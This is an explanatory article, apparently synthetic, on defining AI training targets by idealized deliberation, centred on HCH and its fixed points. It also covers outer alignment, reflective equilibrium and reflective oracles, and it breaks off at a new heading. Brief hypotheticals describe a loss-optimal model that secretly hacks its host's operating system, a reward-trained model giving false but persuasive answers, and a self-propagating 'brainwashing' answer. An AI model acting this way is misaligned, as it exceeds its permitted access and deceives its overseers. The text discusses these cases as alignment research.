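# Training targets defined as the output of an idealized deliberation procedure

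## Defining a target by a procedure instead of a property

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it over many examples until its outputs score well against a standard, called the training target. Usually they use a property target, a feature that a good output must have, such as accuracy or a high helpfulness rating from readers. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using a procedural target instead, which defines the correct output as whatever a particular way of answering questions would return. This procedure is most often an idealized form of human deliberation. The best-known examples are HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers with the help of unlimited copies of themselves, and debate, in which two AI systems each argue as well as possible before a judge.

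### One question, two targets

Suppose a developer wants a model that can read the protocol for a planned trial of a blood-pressure drug and judge whether the trial is well designed. With a property target, the developer needs a test that applies to the answer itself, however it was produced. The test could be accuracy, which requires protocols whose flaws are already known. It could also be a helpfulness rating, which requires a rater who can tell a sound review from one that merely reads well.

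With a procedural target the developer fixes a procedure P instead. For example, a medical statistician gets the protocol and three days, may pass separate questions about sample size, blinding and dropouts to colleagues who work by the same rules, and then writes a verdict. For every question q, the target T is

T(q) = P(q)

If the statistician concludes that the trial is sound, "sound" counts as the correct output in training, even if everyone involved missed a flaw in the randomization. A model that reports the flaw scores worse than one that calls the trial sound.

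Defining the target as the output of a procedure P doesn't constrain what the answer says, so the remaining problems concern P itself. P may not return exactly one answer to each question. A statistician asked the same question in another week might reach a different verdict, so the developer has to fix the circumstances or accept a spread of answers as the target. Procedures that refer to themselves are harder, because their definition is an equation that may have several solutions. Asking whether P's answer is good makes sense only if there is some standard for answers apart from P.

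Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Christine Korsgaard holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them, a view she calls procedural realism. Substantive realism, the rival view, holds that a procedure is correct because it tracks moral truths that exist independently of it. A developer who trains on T(q) = P(q) need not side with Korsgaard, because the equation only defines which answers training treats as right. Whether a drug trial is well designed, for example, still depends on the trial, whatever P outputs. On questions of value, it is much less clear what P's answers should be checked against.

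### From deliberation to a training signal

The procedure is built from the deliberation of H, a human or a group of humans with fixed working rules. The rules are part of the definition, so giving the statistician different instructions changes the target.

In training by imitation, H answers a sample of questions, and training shrinks the difference between the model's answers and H's. In training by reward, the model answers first, H scores the answer, and training pushes the model towards higher scores. If training succeeds completely, the imitation-trained model gives the answer H would have written, while the reward-trained model gives whichever possible answer H would score highest, which may be nothing like what H would have written. For example, if a false but persuasive review of the drug trial would get the highest score, the reward-trained model would give that review. H's approval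 is therefore a property target, unless someone can show that the highest-scoring answer is also the one the procedure would give.

Three days of a statistician's time per question is expensive. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an early post on such targets, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests having the machine consult H 1% of the time and otherwise predict what H would have said. If the training questions are random strings, the predictor can be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense, since nearly all random strings are garbage. Christiano suggests having the predictor forecast which questions will come up in H's work and drawing the training questions from that forecast, so that the machine trains on the kind of question it has to answer.

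### Outer alignment

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize the given loss (the number that training lowers) or reward. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model with that aim, rather than one with another aim that happened to score well.

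Hubinger has also given a stricter condition, which applies to a loss function independently of any training method. A loss function is "outer aligned at optimum" if every possible model that reaches the lowest possible loss is aligned with our goals, meaning it is at least trying to do what we want. Because the model only has to try, the definition allows honest mistakes. A procedural target needs this allowance because a perfect imitation of people includes their errors.

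No real training run reaches the lowest possible loss, but how a model would behave there still matters because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimizes hard for it. A loss function that works with weak models can fail when stronger models reduce the loss further. If a model with the lowest possible loss would be safe, much of that worry goes away, though a model can still go wrong at higher losses.

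However, a commenter on Hubinger's definition objected that no ordinary loss function meets the condition if it is taken literally. For any model M with the lowest possible loss, there is a model M′ that is identical except that it begins each run by hacking the operating system of the computer it runs on. M′ gives the same output as M for every input, and the loss depends only on outputs, so M′ is also optimal, but it is plainly not aligned. The commenter allowed for a possible exception where the loss depends on something besides the output, as it does with a regularization term (a penalty on features of the model itself).

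Hubinger's answer was to count everything the model receives or sends, through any channel, as part of its input and output. The hack then counts as an output, so M and M′ no longer behave alike. This repairs the definition, but it helps in practice only if the loss measures those channels, and a loss that compares two written reviews of a drug trial doesn't measure them. The condition is still useful for the narrower purpose of asking whether we would be content with a model that returned exactly the answers the target prescribes and did nothing else.

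That question takes a simple form when a model is trained to imitate a procedure P, because the best possible imitator reproduces P. Hubinger therefore concludes that the outer alignment of imitative training towards HCH depends on whether HCH is aligned, which in turn depends on the particular humans and the policy they follow. Hubinger counts this as progress because one can reason about a tree of humans part by part, whereas nobody knows what perfect play in a debate looks like. That seems right, but the hard question about a loss function has become a question about how people would behave in a situation no one has ever been in, which is also hard to answer.

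Safety alone is also easy to achieve. If H's instructions are to answer simple arithmetic questions and decline everything else, the procedure poses almost no danger, but it can't judge drug trials. A claim that P is aligned means little unless it specifies H, the instructions, and how hard a question P can handle.

### From reflective equilibrium to "enlightened judgment"

The idea of treating the outcome of a process of reflection as the right answer is older than AI safety. John Rawls gave it an influential form in 1971 as the method of reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from considered moral judgments, made when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the result. They look for principles that would account for those judgments, then revise both in the light of argument until the two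 agree. In its full form, the method requires considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument, which nobody can do.

Critics of Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium has a unique end point and whether that end point is credible, and both questions must also be asked of P. Different people may reach different equilibria, and Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique one. The beliefs in an equilibrium may also fit together without being credible. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, grants that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. This is less of a problem for philosophers, who go on arguing afterwards, than for someone who wants to train a machine on the end point. A programmer would also have little to build on, since *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz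 and Brun, 2021) lists almost no earlier attempts to make the method formally precise.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the outcome of reflection as a goal for AI. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters for helping him, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity, proposing that the AI act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, where those wishes converge.

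The argument for this indirect definition is that a direct one would leave out too much. Yudkowsky compares programmers who write values into a machine to people laying down Ten Commandments. Human psychology has hundreds of drives. Even if the programmers managed to transfer ten of them, the machine would completely disregard the rest, and might, for instance, keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. A procedure that uses human judgment can include values that no programmer thought to list.

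Yudkowsky also saw that the procedure might not produce a single result. Different starting versions could settle into different self-consistent end points or all converge on one, and he was prepared to accept several as long as life under them was good. To check that it would be, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. But an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have found much of it horrifying, including interracial marriage. A judge with today's standards could similarly veto real moral progress, but without a judge the programmers have to trust the procedure. The Last Judge in effect adds a property test to the end of a procedural target, and Yudkowsky left open whether the design would need one.

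Coherent extrapolated volition also left unspecified the step from a person's brain state to that person's extrapolated wishes, which Yudkowsky called "something complicated". Christiano spent several years trying to replace it with something exact. The general approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. The author does not know a simple specification of their actual preferences, and probably none exists. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out a version that he did not consider an adequate solution. He did think it was the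 first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences.

*Implementing our considered judgment* brought the idea closer to something a person could carry out. Christiano imagines spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools plus a function J that answers any other question. R[J] is the resulting way of answering questions. If R[J] = J, further reflection changes nothing, and J is Christiano's considered judgment, which he calls reflective equilibrium, borrowing Rawls's term. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such J exists, but not that it is unique. In January 2016 Christiano restated the idea as HCH and called it the best way he knew to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

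One advantage, which Yudkowsky had already pointed out, is that nobody has to write human values down. The procedure is also more practical than asking what humanity would wish if it had grown up farther together, which nobody can work out. Given any J, even a poor one, a person can produce R[J]'s answer to a question in a few days, and a model can learn from the result.

*Implementing our considered judgment* explicitly asks whether the answers would be good. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgment would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy. Christiano offers a hunch that there is a good chance adults are past some threshold here, since they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the reply. Reflection also cannot supply missing facts, such as the exact weight of Mars or how many patients will drop out of a drug trial. In such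 cases the right answer may be to run an experiment, which Christiano does not consider a defect.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more doubtful about idealization in general. His essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. Carlsmith had treated this view as something like a best guess, but he finds that it has several problems, including circularity and indeterminacy. He concludes that it cannot provide the privileged and authoritative standard some people want from it without strong empirical assumptions. He is criticizing a theory of value, not a training method, so a developer who needs only very good answers can accept much of what he says. His objections are a bigger problem for a developer who hopes the procedure will settle what is worth wanting.

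People who explain HCH often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time, which makes it sound reassuring. Christiano later qualified this comparison, writing that it is not clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" would mean and that HCH is one way to make the phrase concrete. He added that people who use the phrase tend to presume the thinker stays aligned, which can't be taken for granted with HCH or with a human who somehow did live for 10,000 years.

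## HCH: a person who can consult copies of themselves

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. HCH is the resulting arrangement, in which Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Write H(q, M) for the answer H gives to a question q when H can consult a machine M. The definition is then

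HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

for every question q. It has the same form as R[J] = J, Christiano's earlier equation for considered judgment.

Rafael Harth pointed out in the comments that this defines a family of targets, because someone still has to choose the human and how long each copy gets to think. A statistician with an hour and the same statistician with a day give two different HCHs, which may disagree.

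### One question on its way through the tree

Suppose H is the medical statistician, each copy has an hour, and the question is whether the blood-pressure trial enrolls enough patients. The trial is designed to have 70 people in each of two groups and to detect a difference of 5 mmHg (millimeters of mercury) between the drug and a placebo. H could answer this alone, but a simple example makes the steps easy to follow.

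The first H asks the machine two questions. How many patients per group must finish a trial to give it an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mmHg difference, if readings have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg? And what share of patients usually drop out of such trials?

Each question goes to a separate copy of H, who sees nothing else. The copy with the first question knows the standard formula, 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/5)², and passes the arithmetic to another copy, who returns 62.7. The copy who asked rounds this up and replies "63". The copy with the second question looks up comparable trials and replies "about 20%". The H who asked both questions, the only one of the four who saw the protocol, works out that 80% of 70 is 56, which is less than 63, and answers that the trial is too small.

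*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organization Ought, compares HCH with a relay, in which people take turns working on the whole question, each starting from the previous person's notes. A relay can also put a great deal of time into a question, but everyone in it has to absorb notes on the whole problem. In HCH, a copy can answer its part without knowing the larger question, so the copy who does the multiplication need not know that there is a trial.

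The definition treats the machine's answers as instant. If they took real time, the entire tree would have to finish within the first H's hour, and H would gain very little by consulting the machine. With real workers, the organizers could stop H's clock while H waits for an answer, but H would go on thinking. Ought prefers to give the workspace to a different worker whenever an answer comes back. The new worker knows only what the previous one wrote down, so any unwritten hunches are lost.

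### How the recursion ends

Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asked how the process stops. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same, and so will the next copy. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail in this way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies is infinite and no copy does any work on the question. The definition allows this, so H's working rules have to prevent it.

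Vaniver's rule is that Hugh answers the questions he can and splits up those that are too complicated. If he is asked to prove a conjecture, he may see that he could prove it from three lemmas, A, B and C, and ask a copy of himself to prove each one. The copy working on A may want three smaller lemmas first. One of those is easy, so the copy who gets it proves it and returns the proof to the copy working on A. The method does finish, but it is wasteful because copies in different branches might prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

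Kennaway stated the general condition that Hugh must only ask questions that are "smaller" than the one he was asked, in some well-ordered sense, so that no sequence of ever smaller questions can go on forever. Every branch then ends with a copy who answers unaided, and those answers determine all the answers above them. If Hugh breaks the condition, the equation for HCH may have more than one solution.

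It is often hard to say which of two questions in ordinary language is smaller. To answer whether a trial is ethical, H may ask what patients owe to future patients, which looks like a bigger question. Vaniver suggested sending the chain of earlier questions along with each new one, so that a copy can notice when the chain has gone in a circle. A copy can also reply that it made no progress.

A budget of calls guarantees that the process ends, and no one has to judge how large a question is. In Ought's version, the first H receives n calls and decides how many to attach to each sub-question. For example, H might have 1,000 calls and give 300 to the copy working on sample size. If that copy uses 120, the other 180 return to H for use on other sub-questions. A copy with no calls left has to answer without consulting other copies.

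This becomes HCH when n has no limit. Ought would like a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough, but this is unproven.

Kennaway also doubted that the machine adds anything, since at best it gives the answer Hugh would have reached alone, only sooner. That may be true of a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory. But each copy has only an hour, and the copies in the tree can together spend more hours on one question than any person has in a lifetime.

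### Ten levels, ten questions, one day

A commenter called cousin_it found it hard to form any intuition about a tree with no limits and proposed a specific one. Each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, and there are ten levels. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years.

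Asked about the hardest problem such a tree could solve, Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but guessed that it was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". His guess assumes that the people can also pass each other references to stored material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree, and Christiano didn't answer in the thread.

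The total of 1.1 billion people is misleading, because a billion of them are on the bottom level of the tree, where each has one day and nobody to ask. Nobody in the tree can spend a second day on anything, so they can pass on what they understand only in writing. However, H can wait for one answer before asking the next question, so later branches can build on earlier ones. People in the first few branches could develop calculus for people in the rest to use, provided that someone who has never seen calculus can use the written results within their one day.

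According to Hubinger, HCH should be capable enough if H can always break a task that is too hard into easier ones. It will fail at hard problems if they need flashes of intuition that a tree of people can't reproduce. Only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break tasks down, and they can be trained to do it. The claim that hard thinking can be divided this way is called factored cognition, and researchers have tested it with real people.

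### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, now called weak HCH, a copy receives one text question, returns one text answer, and then ceases to exist. Strong HCH adds two features. Christiano's later writing often uses plain "HCH" to mean the strong version.

The first addition lets H ask a copy follow-up questions. H can go back to the copy who said that 20% of patients drop out and ask whether the figure includes people who moved away. That copy still remembers the work behind the answer. Ought treats each state of a copy as a saved version that never changes, so H can ask the copy a follow-up question after its first answer, then return to the same saved version and ask a different one. Real people can't go back to an earlier state of mind, so an experiment has to approximate this with new workers who read the saved workspace.

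The second addition is the pointer, a short label that stands for stored material or for another copy. Without pointers, everything a copy works on has to fit into a message that H can read in the time available. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could read in fifteen minutes. With pointers, H receives the message "sort [list]" and doesn't have to open the list. H can ask one copy to sort the first half, another to sort the second half, and a third to merge the results by comparing the items at the front of each. Each person looks at a few items and handles the rest by label. Similarly, someone in the ten-level tree could receive a whole calculus textbook and open only the page they need.

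### Versions that someone could build

No machine imitates Hugh perfectly, so Christiano defines versions of HCH around systems that could exist. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The human consults P's predictions, and P predicts one person at a time.

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. Suppose P assigns a 50% chance to the statistician always reporting changes in blood pressure in mmHg, and a 50% chance to the statistician always reporting them in percent. When P predicts HCH as a whole, it can use the fact that every copy is the same person, so all the copies use the same unit. In HCHᴾ, P predicts each copy separately. If it does this by sampling from its distribution, two copies use different units half the time, and ten copies all agree with probability 1/512. Any H who relies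 on these answers has to allow for copies that differ slightly from one another.

P might also predict the result of HCH without following the steps. If P can detect the flaw in the trial's randomization, it may predict that such a large tree of statisticians would find and report it. HCHᴾ reports the flaw only if the predicted people find it, each working for an hour. For reasons like these, HCHᴾ generally makes worse predictions, as Christiano says. But it is much easier to implement, because a developer can record what a person writes with the current predictor's help but can't record what HCH writes.

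The reward version, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, A. Its output is what A produces when trained to maximize the score given by a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. Here too, a similar-sounding target, the output that HCH itself would score highest, is out of reach because training towards it would require HCH's own scores. Training towards max-HCHᴬ requires only scores from a person who can consult the current system.

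In the market version, traders bet on what a human will say after consulting the market, and the market's prediction is the machine's answer.

By definition, none of these can be more capable than the predictor, learning algorithm or traders inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably couldn't. A likely reason is that maximizing H's score can produce good answers that H would never have thought of, though it can also produce merely persuasive ones.

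### What the tree can compute

Guesses about general relativity depend on what people are like. Complexity theory, which sorts computational problems by the resources needed to solve them, lets us ask more precisely which problems a tree of H's could solve if H were a reliable but limited computer.

Hubinger answered it in two posts, the second titled *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this quickly form the class P (unrelated to the predictor). Without help, H can solve exactly the problems in P. H can also consult the model, which takes H only the steps needed to write the question and read the answer, and the model can be as powerful as necessary. A training scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class,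 H has some strategy that makes every model with the lowest possible loss answer correctly.

A model that only imitates H, with no tree, accesses P. For weak HCH, Hubinger first proved access to PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The second post raised this to EXP, the problems solvable in an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ for a question of length n. Strong HCH accesses R, the yes-or-no problems that some program can always answer in finite time. These results are all lower bounds.

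The proof for EXP uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time by a fixed rule. In an exponential number of steps the tape can grow far too long to fit in a message. Hubinger's first proof had each copy write out the whole tape for the next, which is why it stopped at PSPACE. The later proof never writes it out:

1. The first H asks what state the Turing machine is in at some step late enough for it to have finished.
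2. The copy who gets this question asks about the step before: what the state was, which symbol was under the head, and which symbols were on either side. The copy then applies the rule and replies.
3. Other copies answer those questions in the same way from the step before that, and so on back to step 0, where H already knows the answer.

The questions stay short because H can refer to a step by its number, and even a large number takes few digits to write. If n = 20, a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps takes 1,048,576, and H can identify any of them with at most seven digits.

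The proof is simpler for strong HCH. A copy carries out one step and passes the tape on as a pointer without reading it, so the tape can be any length and the program can take any number of steps, as long as it eventually halts. Ought also observes that recursion and pointers are enough to run any program.

These theorems show that the tree structure doesn't prevent HCH from solving hard problems, but they are much weaker evidence about what a trained model could do. In the example with n = 20, the weak HCH tree is about a million levels deep, compared with ten in cousin_it's example, and it has more than 2^1,000,000 copies if no answers are reused. EXP also contains problems that provably have no polynomial-time solution, so no practical model could match the target on all of them.

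The proofs assume that H follows a rule without ever making a mistake. A person who made an average of one mistake per million steps would have only about a 37% chance of completing a million steps without error. The proofs also don't require H to use any judgment, so they aren't evidence about whether a tree of statisticians would review a drug trial well.

### A guarded H and a capable one

In Christiano's best case, the system is as capable as the predictor or learner inside it and stays true to the human's enlightened judgment. He thought a more guarded human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect the human's interests.

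Suppose the statistician's rule is to accept only answers that are easy to check. The sample-size calculation passes, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. Then a copy sends back forty pages of unfamiliar theory arguing that the whole design is unsound. If H follows the rule, H discards what may be the most important finding in the tree. If H reads the argument and follows it, H may learn something, or may accept a subtle mistake and pass it upwards. H has more reason to be careful in max-HCHᴬ than in exact HCH, because the answer comes from a learner rewarded for whatever H scores highly rather than from another copy of H.

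Christiano left it open whether a prudent human can achieve both goals. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Christiano's wider approach. He thought Christiano's replies would settle part of an objection but make other difficulties worse. Guarding H against bad arguments could easily do the same, because every copy follows the same rule. If H refuses long arguments, so does every copy in the tree, and an idea that takes forty pages to explain can't get past the first copy that receives it.

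## How many answers satisfy the HCH definition, and which one is reached

The equation HCH(q) = H(q, HCH) has the unknown, HCH, on both sides, and its form does not guarantee exactly one solution. A developer training a model towards HCH needs to know whether a solution exists, whether there is more than one, and which one training will reach.

### Tables that reproduce themselves

Suppose messages have a maximum length, say 10 kilobytes, so that there are only finitely many. The machine is then a giant lookup table T with one reply for each possible question. Give H access to T, ask H every question in turn, and write H's answers into a new table, F(T):

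F(T)(q) = H(q, T)

F turns tables into tables, and HCH is any table for which

T = F(T)

Such a table is a fixed point of F, meaning that if H answers every question again while consulting the table, none of the answers change. The number of fixed points depends on how H uses the machine. We assume for now that H always gives the same answer to the same question with the same table.

For some H's, F has no fixed point. For example, H might be a contrarian who, when asked whether the drug trial is well designed, puts the same question to the machine and reports the opposite of its answer. If T contains "yes" for that question, F(T) contains "no", and vice versa, so no table T satisfies F(T) = T.

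If H instead always repeats the machine's answer, every table of answers is a fixed point, including one that answers "Mars" to every question about drug trials.

The HCH definition has exactly one fixed point if H follows Kennaway's rule of asking only smaller questions. Suppose each question has a size (0, 1, 2 and so on) and H, when answering a question of size n, consults the machine only about questions of size less than n. Let T and T′ be fixed points. H answers questions of size 0 without consulting the machine, so T and T′ agree on those. If they agree on all questions smaller than n, H gets the same replies from both when answering a question of size n, and so writes the same answer. By induction, T and T′ agree on every question.

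The same argument shows that repetition finds the solution. Start from any table, even gibberish. One application of F puts the right answers in place for questions of size 0, the next does so for size 1, and a question of size n is settled after n + 1 rounds. ("Right" here only means what HCH would say.)

A budget of calls also removes the ambiguity, because each copy has fewer calls than the one who asked. But it doesn't make the answer sensible. In the comments on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one reader describes an H who has three calls and wants to know 100 + 100. H asks a copy, "What is 2 × 100?" That copy has two calls and asks the next, "What is 100 + 100?" The last copy has one call left and guesses 150. A larger budget makes the chain longer, but it still ends in the same guess if everyone keeps rewording the question.

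Hubinger agreed that H has to break problems into smaller parts. Otherwise, whatever mechanism selects among the fixed points could have "quite a lot of power over the final result".

### Randomized answers

The contrarian has a solution if the machine may answer at random. Let p be the chance that the machine says "yes". The contrarian then says "yes" with chance 1 − p. A solution requires p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2.

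Brouwer's theorem, which Christiano had used for his considered judgment J, extends this to every H who asks a limited number of questions. By the theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. A randomized table lists a probability for each pair of a question and a possible answer. With finitely many messages, these tables form such a region, which is convex because a mixture of two randomized tables is also a randomized table. If the machine draws each reply independently, the chance that H writes a given answer is a sum of products of the table's entries. A small change in the table therefore changes this chance only slightly, so F is continuous and has a fixed point.

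A graph shows this for a single yes-or-no question. A continuous curve that runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal at least once, and may meet it several times. Brouwer's theorem gives no reason to prefer one crossing over another, and it doesn't guarantee a useful answer. For example, the contrarian's solution is a coin flip, which carries no information about the trial.

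### A toy model with three solutions

The following toy model is an original illustration, not a published result. H has to answer a yes-or-no question. With chance w, H thinks alone and is right with chance r. Otherwise H puts the same question to three copies and follows the majority. If each copy is independently right with chance p, the majority is right with chance 3p² − 2p³. A solution therefore has to satisfy

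p = wr + (1 − w)(3p² − 2p³)

For w = 0.1 and r = 0.6 there are three solutions, at which HCH is right about 7%, 47% and 95% of the time. The person and the working rules are the same in all three.

Suppose a developer repeatedly replaces the copies with whatever H produced in the last round. From a starting accuracy of 60%, accuracy rises to 64%, 70%, 76%, 83%, 89% and 93%, then levels off at 95%. From 40%, it falls to 38%, 35%, 31%, 27% and 22%, and continues down to 7%. The process ends at 47% only if it starts exactly there, because it moves away from that value on both sides.

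Starting from H's unaided accuracy, which seems the natural choice, works here because 60% is above the dividing line. If H alone is right only 40% of the time, the solutions move to about 5%, 53% and 93%, and the same procedure falls to 5%, so consulting copies makes H far less accurate than working alone.

More independent thought removes the extra solutions. The slope of the right-hand side is 6(1 − w)p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5(1 − w). If w is above 1/3, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so any difference between two starting points shrinks with each round. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a single solution, and repeated rounds converge to it from any starting point. For r = 0.6, the two lower solutions disappear at a w of about 0.22. At w = 0.4, H avoids the bad solution, but the only solution left is 74% accurate, so H loses more than half of the accuracy the copies could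 have added.

Real copies of one person would tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes wouldn't be independent. The model also breaks the rule about smaller questions, since H passes the question on unchanged. That is why the model can have several solutions.

### The "universal answer"

The commenter cousin_it, who proposed the ten-level tree, worried about a more sinister solution, in which HCH returns a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. HCH might also return the irrational claim that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Since developers would approximate HCH without simulating a lot of people, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

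Suppose a text u makes anyone who reads it write u. If H consults the machine at least once on every question, the table with u in every row is a fixed point, alongside any sensible fixed points.

Christiano agreed that if the chains of questions don't end, a whole class of tables satisfies the definition, even for one particular H. He thought that if any of these tables is bad, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

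Making every chain of consultations end rules out a u that exists only because the table already contains it. The copies at the bottom consult nobody, so u can appear only if some copy composes it. That could still happen if ordinary deliberation has attractors, which are sets of messages that lead their readers to write more of the same kind.

### HCH as a bounded oracle

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has modelled HCH using reflective oracles, which logicians designed for programs that reason about each other. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define such an oracle as a device that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

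This last rule handles the contrarian M, which queries the oracle on whether M itself returns 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. The oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes M return 1 half the time without breaking any rule.

The required answer jumps as the probability passes p, so the proof that such oracles exist needs Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's that allows a range of values at a single point. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a reworked version of the proof. Again, the oracle need not be unique. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who decide by consulting a reflective oracle will be in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and that every equilibrium of the game has some oracle that produces it. If two drivers want to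 keep to the same side of the road, one oracle has both driving on the left and another has both driving on the right.

Demski points out that a full reflective oracle is far too strong a model of HCH, because it can report the output of any computation, however long. He uses a bounded version that limits the running time of each program, which corresponds to H's hour, and the total size of the tree of calls, which corresponds to Ought's budget. HCH is then a program that simulates H and consults the oracle only about further simulations of H. Conversely, the people in HCH could carry out any bounded oracle program by hand and pass each of its oracle calls to another copy of H.

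A time limit on each program isn't enough by itself. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that runs without finishing, then asks the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer limit. For any computation that halts, enough of these calls will reach a copy with time to complete it. The proposed fix holds every program in a chain of calls to the first one's limit. Only finitely many questions are then short enough to ask, and an equilibrium among them should exist, though a commenter noted that the proof wasn't yet rigorous. HCH would have the same problem if H could give a copy more calls than H had received.

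### A fixed point or a process of improvement

Demski used this model mainly to compare HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to form beliefs about claims one hasn't had time to work out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. It works like a market in which the traders are simple programs that bet on statements, and each day's prices are the probabilities at which the bets balance. The probabilities count as rational if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

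*Bounded Oracle Induction* rebuilds this market on a bounded reflective oracle, so that trades can depend on the current prices even though those prices depend on the trades. Each day's prices are therefore already a fixed point of the kind that defines HCH. Between days, feedback arrives and traders who did well gain influence.

Demski compares HCH to a single day of this market. However large the tree is, it contains only copies of one person at one moment, and "HCH consulting HCH" is just HCH. If the statistician has a poor method of dividing up questions about dropouts, every copy has the same method, and no results from finished trials come back to correct it. A logical inductor would shift weight to a better method. It also provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, and HCH has no comparable guarantee.

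A commenter replied that HCH improves answers by deliberation, while logical induction improves them by trial and error. In the commenter's view, trial and error eventually works but may optimize for something nobody wants. Deliberation can preserve the aims of the person deliberating, but "who knows if it works". Demski thought the distinction was less sharp, because logical induction's standard also describes what it means to revise beliefs well while thinking longer. He granted that he didn't know how to define an improved version of a particular human in this framework. Recording the person's answers, which is all HCH needs, wouldn't be enough.

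Logical induction doesn't settle which fixed point to prefer either. Many probabilities are consistent for a sentence that amounts to "this statement is true", and no trader can profit from the market's choice among them. Different logical inductors give the sentence different probabilities, and all of them satisfy the logical induction criterion.

### Where repeated training ends up

In his overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger writes that a model repeatedly trained to imitate H consulting the model approaches "the fixed point", HCH. He adds in a footnote that this assumes unlimited data, model size and training time. Even with all three, the claim still assumes that there is only one fixed point and that training converges.

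Repeatedly applying F may not settle on one table. There are finitely many deterministic tables, so the process must eventually return to a table it has already produced, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. If the cycle has length one, training has found a fixed point. The contrarian's cycle has length two, alternating between "yes" and "no". It can take extremely long to enter the cycle, because m possible messages allow mᵐ tables.

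Training each model on a mixture of several earlier ones can damp the swings. Suppose the contrarian consults an even mix of the last two models, which answered "yes" 100% and 0% of the time. The next five models answer "yes" 50%, 75%, 38%, 44% and 59% of the time, and later ones approach 50%. But when there are several stable solutions, mixing doesn't determine which one training reaches.

Forecasters have the same problem whenever people act on a forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the actual probability becomes

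f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate only at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper keeps updating the forecast to match what the last one caused, the final forecast depends on the starting point, as in the toy model. It ends at 10% from any start below 60% and at 90% from any start above 60%.

### Self-fulfilling answers

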